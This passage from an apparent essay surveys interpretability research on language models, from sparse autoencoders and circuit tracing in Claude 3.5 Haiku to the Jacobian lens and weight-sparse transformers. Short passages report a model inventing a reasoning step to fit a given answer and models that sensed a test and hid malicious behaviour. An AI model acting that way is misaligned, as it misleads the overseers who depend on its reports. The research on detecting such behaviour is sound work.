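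If this pattern continues, sparse autoencoders will never explain everything in those layers, however large their dictionaries become. But this would be a limit of one type of tool. Engels and colleagues reduced the unpredictable part by using features from earlier layers to help predict it, which suggests that at least some of it has structure that other tools could find.

Some of the missing features may be rare. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tries to find them by training autoencoders on particular subjects. Others may not fit a list of separate directions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that extend over several dimensions, such as a circle for the days of the week. An autoencoder might use a hundred dictionary entries for points around one circle, and a larger autoencoder might divide the same circle more finely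 instead of finding new features.

### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't explain how they combine to produce an answer. Researchers at Anthropic tried to trace the connections in two papers published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

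The researchers first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts the neurons' output from their input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output in that layer and every later one. The table shows the largest transcoders for Haiku and for an 18-layer research model.

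| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the team replaced all the neurons of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match would presumably be better on ordinary text, which contains many words that are easy to predict.

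The substitute differs from the original model half the time, so the team corrects it separately for each prompt. They add "error nodes", which correct the transcoder's errors, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original output for that prompt, but the error nodes and the attention patterns remain unexplained.

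The team then draws a graph of the connections between the prompt, the active features and the output. Each connection contributes the strength of its first feature multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, the connection adds 2 to the total "say Austin" receives. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. The team then groups similar features by hand.

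### From Dallas to Austin

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to favour "Austin". Another path leads straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use a shortcut alongside the two-step method.

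Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital instead, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals. The most convincing test used a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. The team suppressed the Texas features in the first prompt and activated the California features found in the second, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

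These results meet part of the intervention standard, because the account correctly predicted the effects of several changes. However, it does not explain how the neurons carry out the computation. The graph shows that "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin", but not how the neurons store that fact among thousands of others.

Haiku's method of addition can be compared with that of the small networks. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses separate groups of features rather than carrying digits. One group computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Another estimates that the total is around 92, and together they favour 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. They warn against reading too much into such results, because suppressing the features for a number ending in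 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92.

The researchers also labelled some features wrongly at first. Based on examples of ordinary text, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They found the mistake by testing the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No such complete test exists for a feature that seems to represent, say, a harmful request.

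The model's written reasoning can't replace this work, because it is another output of the learned program rather than a record of it. In one case, Haiku worked backwards from an answer it had been given and made up an intermediate result to fit.

### Where the tracing fails

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even for these they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They write that a faithful description would apparently need "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

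Many failures involve attention. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to that word. Researchers already knew that in simpler models, attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph leaves this out because it copies the attention pattern without explaining it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku copied the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of features.

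Error nodes can also leave a behavior entirely unexplained. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, Haiku refused, but the team couldn't trace what led to the refusal because almost everything in the graph at those words was an error node. In a typical example from the 18-layer model, about 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back through features to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes.

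The features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, and larger dictionaries made features even more specific. A researcher has to combine many narrower features to represent the concept "about to say 'during'".

Finally, the substitute may reach the right output by a different method from the original. When the team changed features in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed more with each further layer. The graphs are therefore better at suggesting explanations than at proving them, and Lindsey and colleagues think anyone who used the method to check a model for hidden goals would quite likely miss something important. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outsiders make such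 graphs for popular models with published parameters.

### Words a model could say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations in a middle layer would affect the words the model produces at that point or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to remove anything specific to one context.

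In symbols, let *h* be the activations in the middle layer and *J* the average rate at which the final layer's activations change when *h* does. The model has its own table, *W*, for turning final activations into a score for each word. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens gives every word the score

*W* × *J* × *h*

and the researchers read the words with the highest scores. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", one of these words is "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

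They repeated this with 50 prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens also shows the intermediate results of some calculations in order. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top word was 21 in one layer, 42 about eight layers later (with layers numbered on a scale from 0 to 100), and 49 near the end.

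At any moment, the few directions the lens picks out account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. To test whether the rest matters for this type of reasoning, the team found the intermediate concepts by a separate method and split each into a part the lens covers and a remainder. Swapping the covered part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, although that part made up only 10% to 15% of the concept's variation. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the team prevented the swap from affecting the covered part.

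The lens explains less than a tenth of what happens in a layer by one measure, and most of what matters for these questions by another. But much of the work of producing language takes place outside the part the lens can read, as an experiment with Spanish passages shows. The team gave the model the passages and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the work done outside the lens's range to the way the brain controls posture and breathing.

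The term "workspace" comes from a theory of conscious thought. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed the version that inspired much of the work. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models are conscious.

The lens is useful even without full understanding. In some safety tests, it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" although the model hadn't written that it suspected a test. When the researchers removed these concepts, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. This partly answers Rost's worry about models that detect evaluations, because the activations contained signs of detection that were missing from the output.

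However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. It also shows intermediate results without the procedure that produced them. For example, it can show that "spider" came before 8, but not how the model got from "spider" to 8.

### Explanations written by other models

A person who spent one minute on each of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would need 57 years without a break to label them all. Researchers therefore often ask a language model to write the labels. They show the model texts in which a feature is active and ask for a description. To test the description, they give it alone to a model, ask it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, and score the predictions.

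In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Features are usually easier to describe than neurons, and Ameisen and colleagues found that feature descriptions scored better as their dictionaries grew. They still considered human labels more reliable.

Automation can speed up the labeling of features more easily than it can identify the right features to label. If the dictionary has divided the activity badly, a faster model will still label the wrong features. And if the explanation has 30 million entries, people will need further help to understand it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it may one day be enough for AI systems to understand the features, but developers would then have to trust one network's account of another.

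### Training models to be readable

Developers could train models that people can read, rather than take apart networks that nobody designed to be read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*. She argued that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation in its place. She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

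Her argument is strongest where each input, such as the number of previous offences, already means something. Nobody has written a short list of rules that would let a computer hold a conversation. For language, developers would also have to make the network's internal parts readable.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, attempted this at OpenAI. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had few connections and little capacity to serve several functions at once.

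To measure the result, the team devised 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network held at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

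The team could completely describe one circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections and closes quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which determines the mark the model writes.

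Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested inside other lists, so that the model can close it with one bracket or two. Because the circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.02 in a text of 100, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in the shorter text. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few results show so clearly that researchers have understood a mechanism, because they found the fault by reasoning about the circuit rather than by trial and error.

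Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable unless it becomes larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Mistral Large 4 has more than ten thousand times as many parameters. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best models. Even in the small models, they picked the three circuits they studied by hand because those circuits seemed simple, and each took about a day's work.

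They hope that sparse models can still help to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

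Researchers have since looked at smaller parts. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. That is reasonable because a missing connection does nothing, but it makes the total share of interpretable weights a poor measure of progress. If 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, 99.9% count as interpretable before anyone has explained the weights that produce the model's behavior. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also uses sparse weights to look for circuits, and aims to make the search more efficient.

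### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

*Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the present lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in an April 2025 essay. He compared the tool he hoped for to a brain scan, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. He evidently thinks that models are opaque in practice, since he expects research to change this within years. His goal is also more modest than full understanding, because a model's problems could be detected without it, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain produces speech.

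*The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argued in May 2025 that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour can't be reduced to a few mechanisms that people can follow. In their view, years of work on mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use, and it might be impossible to compress a model of a terabyte or more into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommended starting with large-scale patterns in a model's activity and examining finer details only where necessary.

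Such a limit would make large models opaque to humans in principle. But disappointing tools don't prove that it exists, and neither does the size of the file, since even the giant film-review model used a method that can be described in one sentence. Hendrycks and Hiscott's practical advice is easier to defend because it doesn't require models to be opaque in principle. Researchers used the Jacobian lens to learn a good deal about how models answer two-step questions, and they didn't have to trace the circuits involved.

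Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who had helped work out how a network adds modulo 113, reached a similar practical conclusion from its own experiments. In March 2025 the team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method, a single weighted sum of a layer's activations, at recognising harmful requests of a kind they had not been trained on. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. This is a judgement about what is worth attempting now, so it concerns opacity in practice. A weighted sum that recognises harmful requests may be very useful to a company, but the company learns little from it about what else the model does.

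Lee Sharkey and colleagues support the larger aim and describe the obstacles to it in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They divide reverse-engineering into splitting a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. Researchers have no agreed theory of what the right parts are, and sparse autoencoders split up a layer's activations without directly revealing the mechanisms that act on them. Descriptions often rely on the texts in which a feature is most active, and may be wrong for the rest. The paper presents these as problems for research to solve, which again means opacity in practice, but some of them may have no solution.

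The researcher Naomi Saphra thinks many of her colleagues are mistaken to focus on finished models rather than on how training produces them. Adapting a biologist's remark about evolution, she told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", the usual procedure for adjusting parameters. On this view, a feature might be left over from an early stage of training, and someone who studied only the finished model might look for its purpose and never find one. Her approach addresses the origin standard, which the work on autoencoders and circuits mostly leaves out.

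Among researchers in the field, Gao and colleagues come closest to suggesting a permanent limit. They raise the pessimistic possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". This would be very hard to confirm, but evidence against it would be easier to recognise. Researchers might, for example, describe how a model does something as complicated as finding a fault in a long program, and use the description to predict its mistakes, as they did with nested lists. That would show that at least one complex task can be explained.
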